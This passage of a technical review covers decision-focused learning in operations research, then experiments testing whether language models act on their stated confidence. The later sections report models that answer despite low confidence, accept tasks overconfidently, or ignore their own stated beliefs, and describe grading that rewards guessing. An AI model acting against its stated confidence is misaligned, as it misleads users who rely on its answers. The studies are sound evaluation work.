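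Even net benefit is calculated from recorded outcomes, so it can't show whether a forecast was self-fulfilling in the way van Amsterdam and colleagues describe.

Machine-learning researchers often report accuracy rather than a proper score such as the Brier score or log loss. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes/no classification reported accuracy, which matches a user's payoff only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Fewer than 15% reported a proper score.

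## Experiments with models trained on decision cost

Flores and colleagues fitted a breast cancer model to a particular decision by tuning it to one treatment threshold. The same idea has developed into a field of research within operations research, where predictions feed into routing, stock control and scheduling. The usual method in operations research is predict-then-optimise, which fits a model for accuracy and then chooses the best action as if the model's predictions were true. Decision-focused learning instead fits the model to minimise the cost of the decisions it leads to.

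### A worse fit that makes better choices

A driver chooses between routes A and B each morning after checking a traffic indicator, x, which is 0, 1 or 2 equally often. Route B costs 1 less than A when x is 0 or 1, and 8 more when x is 2. The driver should therefore take B unless x is 2. But the driver's model can only fit a straight line to B's extra cost.

The line with the lowest squared error is −2.5 + 4.5x. It predicts extra costs of −2.5, 2 and 6.5, so at x = 1 the driver takes A and loses 1. The line −3 + 2x predicts −3, −1 and 1. Its squared error is about four times as large, mostly because of its error at x = 2, but a driver who uses it takes the right route every time.

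The cause is misspecification, since the true relationship isn't a straight line. The least-squares line has the wrong sign at x = 1 because that brings it closer to the large cost at x = 2. More mornings of data wouldn't fix this, but a curve through all three points would. Minimizing log loss gives the same line as least squares if the model forecasts a normal distribution with a fixed spread around the line. So the model with the lowest log loss in its family can lead to worse decisions than another model in the same family, even with unlimited data.

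Mo Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) uses a similar example to show that the decision also affects which data are worth collecting. One route always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a feature between 0 and 8. The best choice changes when the feature is about 1, but the least-squares line puts the change at 4. Extra observations near 1 would help the driver most, while those above 4 mainly improve the fit where the choice is already clear. Liu also points out that if the uncertain route cost 5 more wherever it was already the worse choice, KL divergence would measure a large change, but the driver should still make the same choices.

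### The decision loss and its flat gradient

The decision loss of a prediction is the true cost of the action it leads to, minus the true cost of the action that would have been cheapest. Let c be the list of true costs, ĉ the predicted costs, and w*(c) the cheapest allowed decision when the costs are c. For a journey, w would contain a 1 for each road the driver uses and a 0 for each of the others, so c·w is the total cost. Then:

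decision loss = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

Regret here is relative to the best action in hindsight, which is a stricter standard than the best action under the true probabilities. But the second term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the model with the lowest average decision loss also has the lowest regret.

Developers usually train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent doesn't work with the decision loss. At x = 1, the driver's loss is 1 for any positive prediction and 0 for any negative one. Lowering the prediction from 2 to 1.9 improves it, but the driver still takes A, so the loss stays at 1. The gradient is zero everywhere except at a prediction of exactly 0, where the loss jumps. Larger linear problems have the same difficulty, because the best decision stays the same over whole regions of predicted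 costs and changes abruptly at their borders.

### The SPO+ surrogate

One solution is to train on a different loss that has a useful gradient and leads to similar decisions. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed the best-known of these surrogates, called SPO+ after the paper's title:

SPO+ loss = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c)

They derive it from the decision loss in three steps:

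1. Split the cost of the chosen decision, c·w*(ĉ), into (c − αĉ)·w*(ĉ) and αĉ·w*(ĉ) for some number α, and replace the first part with its maximum over all allowed decisions. This can only raise the loss, and if α is large enough the increase disappears.
2. Set α to 2 for every case, so that the loss no longer has to find a separate α for each prediction.
3. Replace ĉ·w*(ĉ) with ĉ·w*(c). This can't lower the loss either, because w*(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under the predicted costs.

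The SPO+ loss is never below the decision loss, and it is convex, so gradient methods don't get stuck in a local minimum when the model is linear. For the two routes, it is zero if the predicted difference has the right sign and is at least half as large as the true difference. Otherwise, it grows by 2 for each unit that the predicted difference moves in the wrong direction.

| Line for B's extra cost | Mean squared error | Average decision loss | Average SPO+ loss |
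|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 + 4.5x (least squares) | 4.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| −3 + 2x | 17.7 | 0 | 2.00 |
| −5 + 4.5x | 10.8 | 0 | 0 |

SPO+ is only a stand-in for decision cost, and here it gives −3 + 2x a higher loss than the least-squares line even though −3 + 2x leads to better decisions. But minimising SPO+ produces a line that leads to correct decisions, such as −5 + 4.5x.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, if the model can represent any relationship and data are unlimited, minimising SPO+ gives the best decisions under certain conditions. The most important is that the costs are spread symmetrically around their mean. When costs are skewed, SPO+ can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose B costs 1 less than A on 60% of mornings and 8 more on the other 40%, and the driver cannot tell which kind of morning it is. B costs 2.6 more on average, so least squares predicts a difference of 2.6 and the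 driver correctly takes A. The average SPO+ loss, however, is lowest at a prediction of −0.5, so the driver takes B every day.

Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, add bounds showing that a small excess SPO+ loss implies a small excess decision loss. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still trains with this surrogate loss, in a version of the method for robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that remain good when costs turn out badly.

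### Differentiating through the optimiser

Some decisions change smoothly with the predictions, so the decision loss itself has a gradient that gradient descent can use. Suppose a company divides its trucks between routes A and B, and congestion on each route adds 5 times the square of that route's share of the trucks. If B's predicted extra cost is q, the best share for B is 0.5 − q/20, provided this is between 0 and 1. Lowering the prediction at x = 1 from 2 to 1.9 now raises B's share from 40% to 40.5%, and the true cost falls slightly.

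Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, show how to calculate this gradient for problems with many decisions and constraints. By the chain rule, the gradient is the effect of the model's parameters on the best decision, multiplied by the effect of that decision on the true cost. The first factor is hard to calculate because the best decision comes from a solver rather than a formula. But the best decision always satisfies certain equations, called the KKT conditions, and differentiating them gives linear equations for how the decision shifts when the parameters change. When decisions jump, as in choosing a single route, researchers often add a small quadratic term like the congestion cost so that the method can still be used.

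### Losses that don't need a solver

SPO+ and differentiation both require solving an optimisation problem again and again during training, which is slow if the problem is hard. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, avoid this with a loss they call WISE. It relies on two properties of decisions with linear costs. Multiplying all the predicted costs by the same positive number doesn't change the decision, so only their relative sizes matter. And multiplying all the true costs by some number multiplies the loss from a bad decision by the same number, so expensive cases deserve more weight. If |c| is the overall length of the cost vector, the loss is:

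WISE loss = |c| × (squared distance between ĉ and c/|c|)

If we treat B's extra cost as the only uncertain quantity, the targets for the driver's three cases become −1, −1 and 1, and the weights become 1, 1 and 8. The best line is about −1.39 + 1.17x, which predicts −1.39, −0.22 and 0.95 and picks the right route in all three cases. Unlike SPO+, WISE has the correct minimum even when costs are skewed, provided the model is flexible enough. But its formula doesn't include the list of allowed decisions, so it can't direct a model's limited accuracy towards the roads that matter most for a particular journey.

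Wan and Liu tested WISE on choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within two capacity limits. It clearly beat ordinary least squares and several decision-focused methods when there were only 100 to 400 training cases and misspecification was mild. On a route-planning problem, it trained 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods. Its routes were better than theirs when the linear model was correct, and about as good when the model was badly wrong.

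A survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), also called *Decision-Focused Learning*, compared eleven other methods on seven problems and released the code. Liu describes others that learn a separate loss for each case, train a neural network to imitate the solver, or predict the decision directly.

### Results with misspecified models

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on simulated journeys across a 5-by-5 grid with 40 roads. The cost of each road depended on five observed features. The model was always linear, but the true relationship was a polynomial of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so the model was more misspecified at higher degrees. They ran 50 simulations for each setting.

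At degrees 1 and 2, SPO+ and least squares made similarly good decisions, with least squares slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees SPO+ generally did best, and its lead grew with the degree. Elmachtoub and Grigas describe this as making "better" wrong predictions. They also tried random forests, a flexible method that can learn curved relationships but needs more data. Random forests did badly with 100 training cases, but with 5,000 they did about as well as the linear model trained on SPO+, even though they were trained only for accuracy. A test on simulated investment portfolios showed a similar pattern, but there SPO+ did better than the other methods only when the misspecification was more severe.

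Donti and colleagues used real records for two of their three tests. In the first of these two, a grid operator schedules electricity generation for each hour of the next day. They trained neural networks on seven years of data and tested them on the following 21 months. Each unit of shortage cost a hundred times as much as a unit of excess, and generation could change only gradually from hour to hour. The network trained on squared error predicted demand most accurately. The network trained on decision cost was less accurate, but its schedules cost 38.6% less.

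This is strong evidence that predictive accuracy and decision quality can diverge, but they diverged here partly because of how Donti and colleagues turned predictions into probabilities. They assumed that errors follow a normal distribution with a constant spread, which they knew was false, because that assumption is common and easy to compute. If we ignore the other terms in the cost, the operator should schedule close to the 99th percentile of demand, because shortages are a hundred times as costly as excess, so a rough assumption about the tails matters a great deal. A model trained for accuracy on a better distribution might have closed some of the gap, but the comparison didn't include one.

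It did include a simpler alternative, which kept squared error but periodically gave more weight to the cases with the most expensive mistakes. Schedules from full decision training cost only 8.6% less than those from this reweighted network. By these figures, reweighting achieved about 85% of the saving, though its results varied widely between runs.

The second real task was to decide when to charge and discharge a large battery, based on forecasts of electricity prices. Decision training gave a better average result in all four settings, by between 2% and 102%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Its results were more consistent. In one setting, the average cost was −2.92 with a spread of 0.30 across ten runs, compared with −1.45 and a spread of 4.67 for the network trained on squared error. (A negative cost is a gain.)

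The remaining test used simulated inventory decisions, so Donti and colleagues knew the true relationship. When it was linear, fitting a linear model by log loss gave the best decisions. When it was nonlinear, the linear model did very badly when trained on log loss and much better when trained on decision cost. A flexible model trained on log loss could represent the true relationship but needed more data, and training on decision cost beat it on the smaller samples.

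The experiments also tested policy networks, which skip the forecast and map an agent's observations directly to actions. These networks were trained directly on payoff, as in reinforcement learning, including for language models. In the inventory test, they did worse than forecasting models trained on decision cost. On the electricity task, they couldn't reliably learn to respect the limits on hourly changes.

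### When plain prediction learns faster

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that when the model family contains the truth, training for accuracy can reach the best decisions with much less data than training on decision cost.

In Hu and colleagues' simplest example, x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The outcome equals x plus random noise, and the best action depends only on whether x is positive. The model predicts x − θ, and the true value of θ is 0. Acting on a model with the wrong θ gives an average regret of θ²/2. If the noise has a variance of 1, the least squares estimate of θ from n cases has a variance of 1/n, so its average regret is 1/(2n). The regret from training on decision cost has no such simple formula, so they simulated it. On a log-log plot of regret against n, the slope was −1.02 for least squares and −0.669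 for decision training. Ten times as much data therefore cut regret by a factor of about 10 with least squares, but less than 5 with decision training.

Decision training is slower because it discards information. In the driver's example, every line that crosses zero between x = 1 and x = 2 has a decision loss of zero, so the loss gives no way to tell which is closest to the truth. Least squares uses the size of every outcome to locate the line. Without noise, least squares could recover θ exactly from a single observation, whereas decision training could only place θ between two observed values of x.

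How much this matters depends on how often the best two actions are nearly tied. Hu and colleagues use a number α to describe how rare these near-ties are. The chance that the gap between the best action and the next best is positive but smaller than a small δ is at most proportional to δ^α, so a larger α means fewer near-ties. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, regret shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(1 + α)/2) for least squares and n^(−(1 + α)/(2 + α)) for decision training.

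| α | Fall in the regret bound with ten times the data: least squares | Decision training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limit on close calls) | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 (as in the simple example) | 10-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 2 | 32-fold | 5.6-fold |

They also prove that no method can improve on the decision-training rate in general if it assumes only that the right policy is in its family. Least squares can because it makes the stronger assumption that the family contains the true relationship between features and costs.

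Hu and colleagues then ran their own version of the 5-by-5 route test, where the true costs were a degree-5 polynomial. They used SPO+ to represent decision training because they couldn't feasibly minimise the decision loss itself. They trained each method on between 50 and 1,000 cases.

| Type of model | Method with the lower regret |
|---|---|
| Linear in 31 terms that include the true relationship | Least squares |
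| Linear in the five raw features (misspecified) | SPO+ |
| Flexible kernel model | Least squares |

The results for the kernel model matter most in practice, since few people know the correct 31 terms in advance. With least squares, its regret fell towards zero and was only slightly higher than the correct model's. The misspecified linear model made better decisions with SPO+ than with least squares, but its regret could still be high compared with a flexible model's. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SPO+ with the kernel model, because training on more than 500 cases took so much computation that the researchers had to use a less exact method.

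These proofs cover costs that are linear in the decision. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, studied smooth nonlinear costs, such as those in many inventory and investment problems. If the model family is correct, average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n with either kind of training. In large samples, however, fitting by log loss gives both a lower average regret and a lower chance of exceeding any given level of regret, because it estimates a correct model's parameters as precisely as possible. If the family is misspecified, training on decision cost does better in large samples.

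Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, measure how much misspecification worsens decisions. Assuming unlimited data, they compare the decisions from the model with the lowest log loss in the family with those from the model that is best for decisions. If the difference is large, decision training is less likely than fitting by log loss to lead to high regret. If the model is nearly correct, fitting by log loss can still be the safer choice. The large-sample result, taken literally, would favour decision training even then, because every real model is at least slightly wrong.

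Which training method is better also depends on the amount of data. Suppose, for illustration, that with n training cases, fitting by log loss gives an average regret of 0.01 + 1/n relative to the best model in the family, and decision training gives 1.5/n. The 0.01 comes from misspecification and remains however large n is. Decision training is then better only with more than 50 cases. If the misspecification term is 0.001, it is better only with more than 500.

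### Hybrid losses

A developer can also combine the two objectives. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest adding a squared-error term to the training objective to keep predictions realistic, and Donti and colleagues expect that developers will usually use a weighted combination of log loss and decision cost in practice. In the driver's example, the line −4.6 + 4.5x leads to the right route every time and has a mean squared error of 8.9, half that of −3 + 2x. But it predicts −0.1 at x = 1, so a small estimation error could reverse the choice.

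The weight on the prediction loss also matters. If the driver adds mean squared error to the decision loss with a weight above 1/12, the least-squares line becomes the best choice again, and the driver goes back to taking the wrong route at x = 1. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance during training on a budget allocation problem. The gradient of the prediction loss was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger than that of the decision loss, and the two often pointed in conflicting directions. Simply adding the two losses would let the prediction loss dominate.

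They solve this by scaling the two gradients to the same length and starting training in the direction halfway between them. In one version, the influence of the prediction loss then fades, so that the model learns roughly realistic values first and improves its decisions later. They report lower regret and more stable training on three problems. *A Note on Task-Aware Loss via Reweighing Prediction Loss by Decision-Regret* (2022) weights prediction errors by the regret of the resulting decisions, an approach closer to Donti and colleagues' reweighted network. The betting objective of Hubáček and Šír, which rewards a model for differing from the odds, is another hybrid.

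### What decision training costs

The most obvious drawback of decision-focused training is the extra computation. A forecaster can use standard software to fit a model for accuracy, but most decision-focused methods call a solver for every gradient. Solver-free losses such as WISE reduce this computation, though so far mainly for decisions with linear objectives.

The predictions also become harder to interpret. In an example from Elmachtoub and Grigas, the lines that minimise decision loss look nothing like the data, even though they lead to the right choice in every training case. When costs are linear, multiplying all the predictions by ten leaves the decision loss unchanged, so a predicted cost of 3 may not mean 3 minutes or 3 dollars. Hu and colleagues consider this a serious drawback for people who use a model to support their own judgment, who then can't check the prediction against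 what they know or use it to answer other questions.

But interpretability can also be a reason to use decision training. If people need to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, the developer may have to use a simple model, such as a short decision tree. Simple models are usually misspecified, and when they are, decision training finds the version that leads to the best decisions.

A model trained for one task may also fail when the task changes. Suppose the city introduces a toll of 3 on route A. When x is 2, B costs 8 more than A before the toll, so the driver should still take A. The line −3 + 2x predicts a difference of only 1, so the driver takes B and loses 5. The least-squares line predicts a difference of 6.5, and with this toll it leads the driver to the right route every time. The line that minimised SPO+ also works with this toll, but would fail at any toll between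 4 and 8. The least-squares line fails on some tasks too, including the original one without a toll. However, its errors are smaller on average, so fewer changes in the task will lead to wrong choices. A company that changes its prices often would therefore have to keep retraining a decision-focused model.

### Choosing between the approaches

The evidence favours starting with plain prediction, using as flexible a model as the data can support. The developer also has to predict the right quantity. Liu explains that if costs are linear and only the costs are uncertain, their averages are enough. But if a shop pays 4 for each item it stocks and each lost sale costs it 10, it should order the 60th percentile of demand, so even a perfect forecast of average demand could lead to the wrong order. Liu notes that with several products there may be no single set of numbers that leads to the best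 order, so the shop may need the full distribution of demand.

Decision training is worth trying when the task is known and unlikely to change, and either the model has to stay simple or there are too few data to fit a flexible one well. Since nobody knows in advance how much misspecification will worsen decisions, the developer should train one version on decision cost and another on predictive accuracy, then compare their decision costs on new data. If the decision-trained version does better, the developer should check whether a more flexible predictor or a better distribution would remove the difference. Flexible predictors with enough data removed it in the route tests. If that fails or is too expensive, the developer has good reason to train on decision cost, and can add a small weight on accuracy if people will read the predictions or the task might change.

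## Experiments on whether language models act on their stated confidence

In decision-focused learning, a solver chooses the action. A language model acting as an agent usually has no solver and produces both the forecast and the action as text, and the two can disagree. In some KellyBench runs, for example, models wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it. Researchers have therefore asked models for a probability and a decision on the same question, and checked whether the decision is the best one given that probability.

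### Penalties for wrong answers

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a test they call RiskEval, which gave ten language models exam questions and told them how answers would be scored. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0. If a model's answer is right with probability c, its expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so answering beats abstaining only if c is above λ/(1 + λ).

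With λ at 10, the threshold for answering is 10/11, or about 0.91. A model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. With λ at 100, the threshold is about 0.99.

As the penalty rose to 100, the models kept answering most questions and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

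Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, counting every answer with a stated confidence below the threshold as an abstention. The table shows results for four of the models at penalties of 10 and above. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of extremely hard questions, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. Payoffs are divided by 1 + λ so that they can be compared across penalties. The last column is the gain we would expect from the rule if the model's stated confidence were accurate.

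| Model and test | Calibration error | Payoff from own decisions | Payoff with the rule | Actual gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, HLE | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, HLE | 0.841 | −0.853 | −0.169 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, HLE | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, HLE | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
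| GPT-5-nano, GPQA | 0.089 | −0.274 | 0.000 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPQA | 0.259 | −0.289 | −0.019 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, GPQA | 0.070 | −0.107 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, GPQA | 0.066 | −0.063 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but fail to act on it. The HLE results support only part of this conclusion, because all ten models were badly calibrated there, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence was 0.91. If that confidence had been accurate, answering too often would have lowered its score by only 0.06. It actually lowered the score by 0.68, because most of the answers were wrong. GPT-5-nano is a better example of a model failing to act on its stated uncertainty, since its average confidence was only 0.51 and it still answered most questions.

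Even with the rule, all ten models scored below 0 on HLE, so they would have done better by never answering. GPT-5-nano's large gain came mainly from not answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash still scored −0.462 with the rule, because it was highly confident in many wrong answers.

GPQA provides stronger evidence that models don't act on useful forecasts. GPT-5-nano was fairly well calibrated on it, and the rule raised its payoff by about as much as its stated confidence implied. But the best payoff any model achieved with the rule was 0.007, so the benefit again came almost entirely from avoiding losses. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, most models were nearly always right and the rule changed little. GPT-5-nano was underconfident on these problems, so the rule discarded correct answers and lowered its payoff, averaged over all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425.

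The prompt may also have encouraged answering, because its instructions were to "Provide your best answer in your own words" and then state a confidence. A model that doesn't reason first has already answered when it produces that number. The models also had to work out the threshold from the penalty themselves.

### Contracts for coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked for the probability first and found that models' decisions matched it much more closely. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code or lost $1 for incorrect code, and it saw the result before the next offer. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting or declining every contract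 would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

Across 512 such series, nearly all of the models' decisions were consistent with accepting a contract when their stated probability of success was above some threshold. But every model was overconfident, so decisions that made sense given its forecasts could still earn little. GPT 4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts offered and made more money, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve and its stated probabilities fell only a little.

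Barkan and colleagues used the thresholds to measure risk aversion. At its threshold, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If p is the threshold, w the model's current profit and u(w) the value the model places on that profit, then:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no profit so far has a threshold of 0.7. If we set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, then u(−1) must be −0.7/0.3, or about −2.33, so the model weighs losing a dollar more than twice as heavily as gaining one. Someone who cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 0.5. By this measure, every model was risk-averse at every level of profit.

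However, a model that discounts its own forecasts could make the same choices. If it says 0.7 but acts as though its chance of success were 0.5, it will be indifferent at 0.7 without being risk-averse. The prompt also urged models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to learn from past failures. Because the stakes were always $1, the experiment didn't test whether models adjust their threshold when the payoffs change, which the RiskEval models failed to do.

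### Confidence about a hidden piece

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, studied a chess variant in which each player can secretly make a different piece the royal one. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, a model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Joshi could check these probabilities against the game's records.

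Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece 62 times after giving it at least a 50% chance of being the royal one, and was right once. In the first batch of games, its Brier score on captures was 0.145, compared with 0.020 for spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces. Almost all of the difference came from the high-confidence captures. Other models did less badly, but on very few captures. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8.

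These results are better evidence of bad forecasts than of bad decisions. None of the predictors Joshi tried, including one with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat equal probabilities once players could move the royal status. A good forecaster would therefore have expressed much more doubt. Captures are also a biased sample, because players can more easily take pieces that opponents leave exposed.

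The moves seem to have had little to do with the forecasts. In 74% of the 91 captures where Flash-Lite had named at least two possible squares, it took a piece on a square it hadn't named, about the rate expected by chance. Such a capture isn't necessarily a mistake, because taking an ordinary piece is often a good chess move. In one game, the model gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, captured a piece on a third square for tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be the royal one. The result of the game didn't show that the forecast was wrong.

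### Tests that find closer agreement

Models can also respond to a threshold when researchers state it in the prompt. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told four models to answer only if their confidence was above a given percentage. GPT-4o abstained more often when the percentage was higher and when its confidence on the same question had been low in an earlier test. But it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only 46%. Gemma 3 hardly abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt.

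They also altered Gemma's internal activity to raise or lower its confidence. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7% of the time when pushed hardest towards high confidence. This is good evidence that confidence affects the decision to abstain, but it doesn't show that the decision is a best response.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether one underlying belief could explain a model's answers to 16 different questions about the same case. The cases came from kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. Some of the questions described the same decision in different ways. For example, a probability threshold of one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to a bet at 2:1 odds.

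For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers predicted the other answers well, even for question types or subjects that the researchers hadn't used to fit their method. Weaker models were much less consistent. This suggests that RiskEval, whose ten models all date from 2025, may understate how well the strongest models of late 2026 act on their beliefs. But the contract study shows that a model can act consistently on a wrong belief.

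A stated probability may also leave out information the model uses to decide. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that in several settings, including decisions about heart disease, a model's action contained predictive information that its stated probability did not. A mismatch between the two can therefore mean that the stated probability is incomplete, not that the decision is bad.

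Reasoning before acting may improve the decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the small open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a simple grid. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its goals from its choices, then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best action under those beliefs. Reasoning cut the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268, although the estimated beliefs became less precise. But the goal estimates were weak. Before reasoning, they predicted only 29% of the model's actions, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible moves. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from measuring the goals better after reasoning.

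### Rewards for guessing and for honest confidence

One proposed cause of the failure to abstain is the way developers grade models. Many tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. This is the RiskEval rule with λ at 0, under which a guess never scores lower than an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating confidence thresholds in the instructions of widely used tests, such as the software-repair test SWE-bench, and penalising errors accordingly.

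In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that supports this explanation. They trained versions of the open model Qwen3-14B with and without a penalty for errors, then scored both with a penalty. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the version trained with a penalty averaged +0.034 and the other averaged −0.133. On a second set, NQ-Open, they averaged −0.037 and −0.347 respectively. Training without a penalty encouraged guessing, but even the model trained with one scored slightly worse on NQ-Open than if it had never answered.

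A common training method can also prevent the model from learning from the penalty. The developer samples several responses to a question and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. In the reward that Terven and colleagues used, an answer earns 1 − t if correct and −t if wrong, where t is the threshold. If every sampled response is an answer, t lowers all the rewards equally and cancels out of the comparison, so the penalty has no effect until the model sometimes abstains.

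Another remedy is to reward honest confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence q, and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, reporting q = p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p². The reward therefore encourages accuracy as well as honesty.

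Using log loss in the same formula could reward wrong answers. A model with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it gave its best answer and stated 50% confidence. It could score 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. With natural logarithms, the wrong answer has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty avoids this problem because it is bounded.

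Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy task. The model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so it had no calibration error and no correct answers. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. However, this reward only trains the model to report its confidence. It doesn't teach the model when to act on that confidence, because it includes neither abstention nor the user's payoffs.

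### An external decision rule

A developer can instead leave the decision to ordinary software, as Wang and colleagues did when they imposed the threshold. Terven and colleagues tested this more fully with Qwen3-14B. They measured the model's confidence by asking it whether a proposed answer was true and comparing the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". The table shows average results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, with the same reward as before.

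| Method | TriviaQA payoff | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those given | NQ-Open payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 |
| Rule with raw confidence | −0.075 | 71% | 36% | −0.229 |
| Rule with calibrated confidence | +0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 |
| Rule with a trained answer checker | +0.042 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

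The rule did worse than never answering until the researchers calibrated the confidence on 500 other TriviaQA questions. Calibration couldn't improve the ranking of answers, though, so the rule still had to reject many correct ones. The checker, a version of the model trained to recognise correct answers, separated right from wrong answers better, so the system could answer more questions with fewer mistakes.

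None of the methods had a positive payoff on NQ-Open, because the calibration from TriviaQA didn't transfer. At a threshold of 0.65, at most 35% of the answers a calibrated checker accepts should be wrong, but 46% were. Automatic grading had rejected some valid answers. Correcting those found in a partial human review raised the checker's average payoff to −0.004, still no better than never answering. A developer who uses an external rule therefore needs calibration data from the kind of questions the system will face.

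## From training on prediction to acting as an agent

A language model trained on log loss gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To turn the model into an agent, a developer draws tokens from those probabilities and sends some of the output to other software as commands. This uses a forecast of what a person would write as a policy for choosing actions. Robotics researchers do something similar in behaviour cloning, where they fit a policy to an expert's recorded actions, often by minimising log loss, and then let it control the robot.

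A model that samples its actions from its predictions doesn't select for the best action. If experts in some position play a winning move 60% of the time and a losing one 40%, a perfectly calibrated model will play the losing move 40% of the time too. The model's outputs also become its later inputs, so it can end up in situations that its training records don't contain.

### Average loss and coverage

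Many systems use best-of-N sampling, in which the developer draws N responses and uses a checker, such as a set of software tests, to pick one that works. The model then only needs to make a good response likely enough to appear at least once in N attempts.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a quantity they call the coverage profile. It compares the probability that the model gives a response with the probability that the source of the training data gives it:

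Cov_N = share of the source's responses for which (source's probability / model's probability) ≥ N

This is the share the model fails to cover, so lower is better. Suppose the source gives the correct answer to a question with probability 0.5 and the model gives it with probability 0.005, a ratio of 100. Ten attempts by the model will include the correct answer 5% of the time, 100 attempts 39% of the time and 1,000 attempts 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the uncovered share determines how far best-of-N sampling falls short of a policy that can do the task. The training data must contain successful responses, because coverage only counts responses that the source produces.

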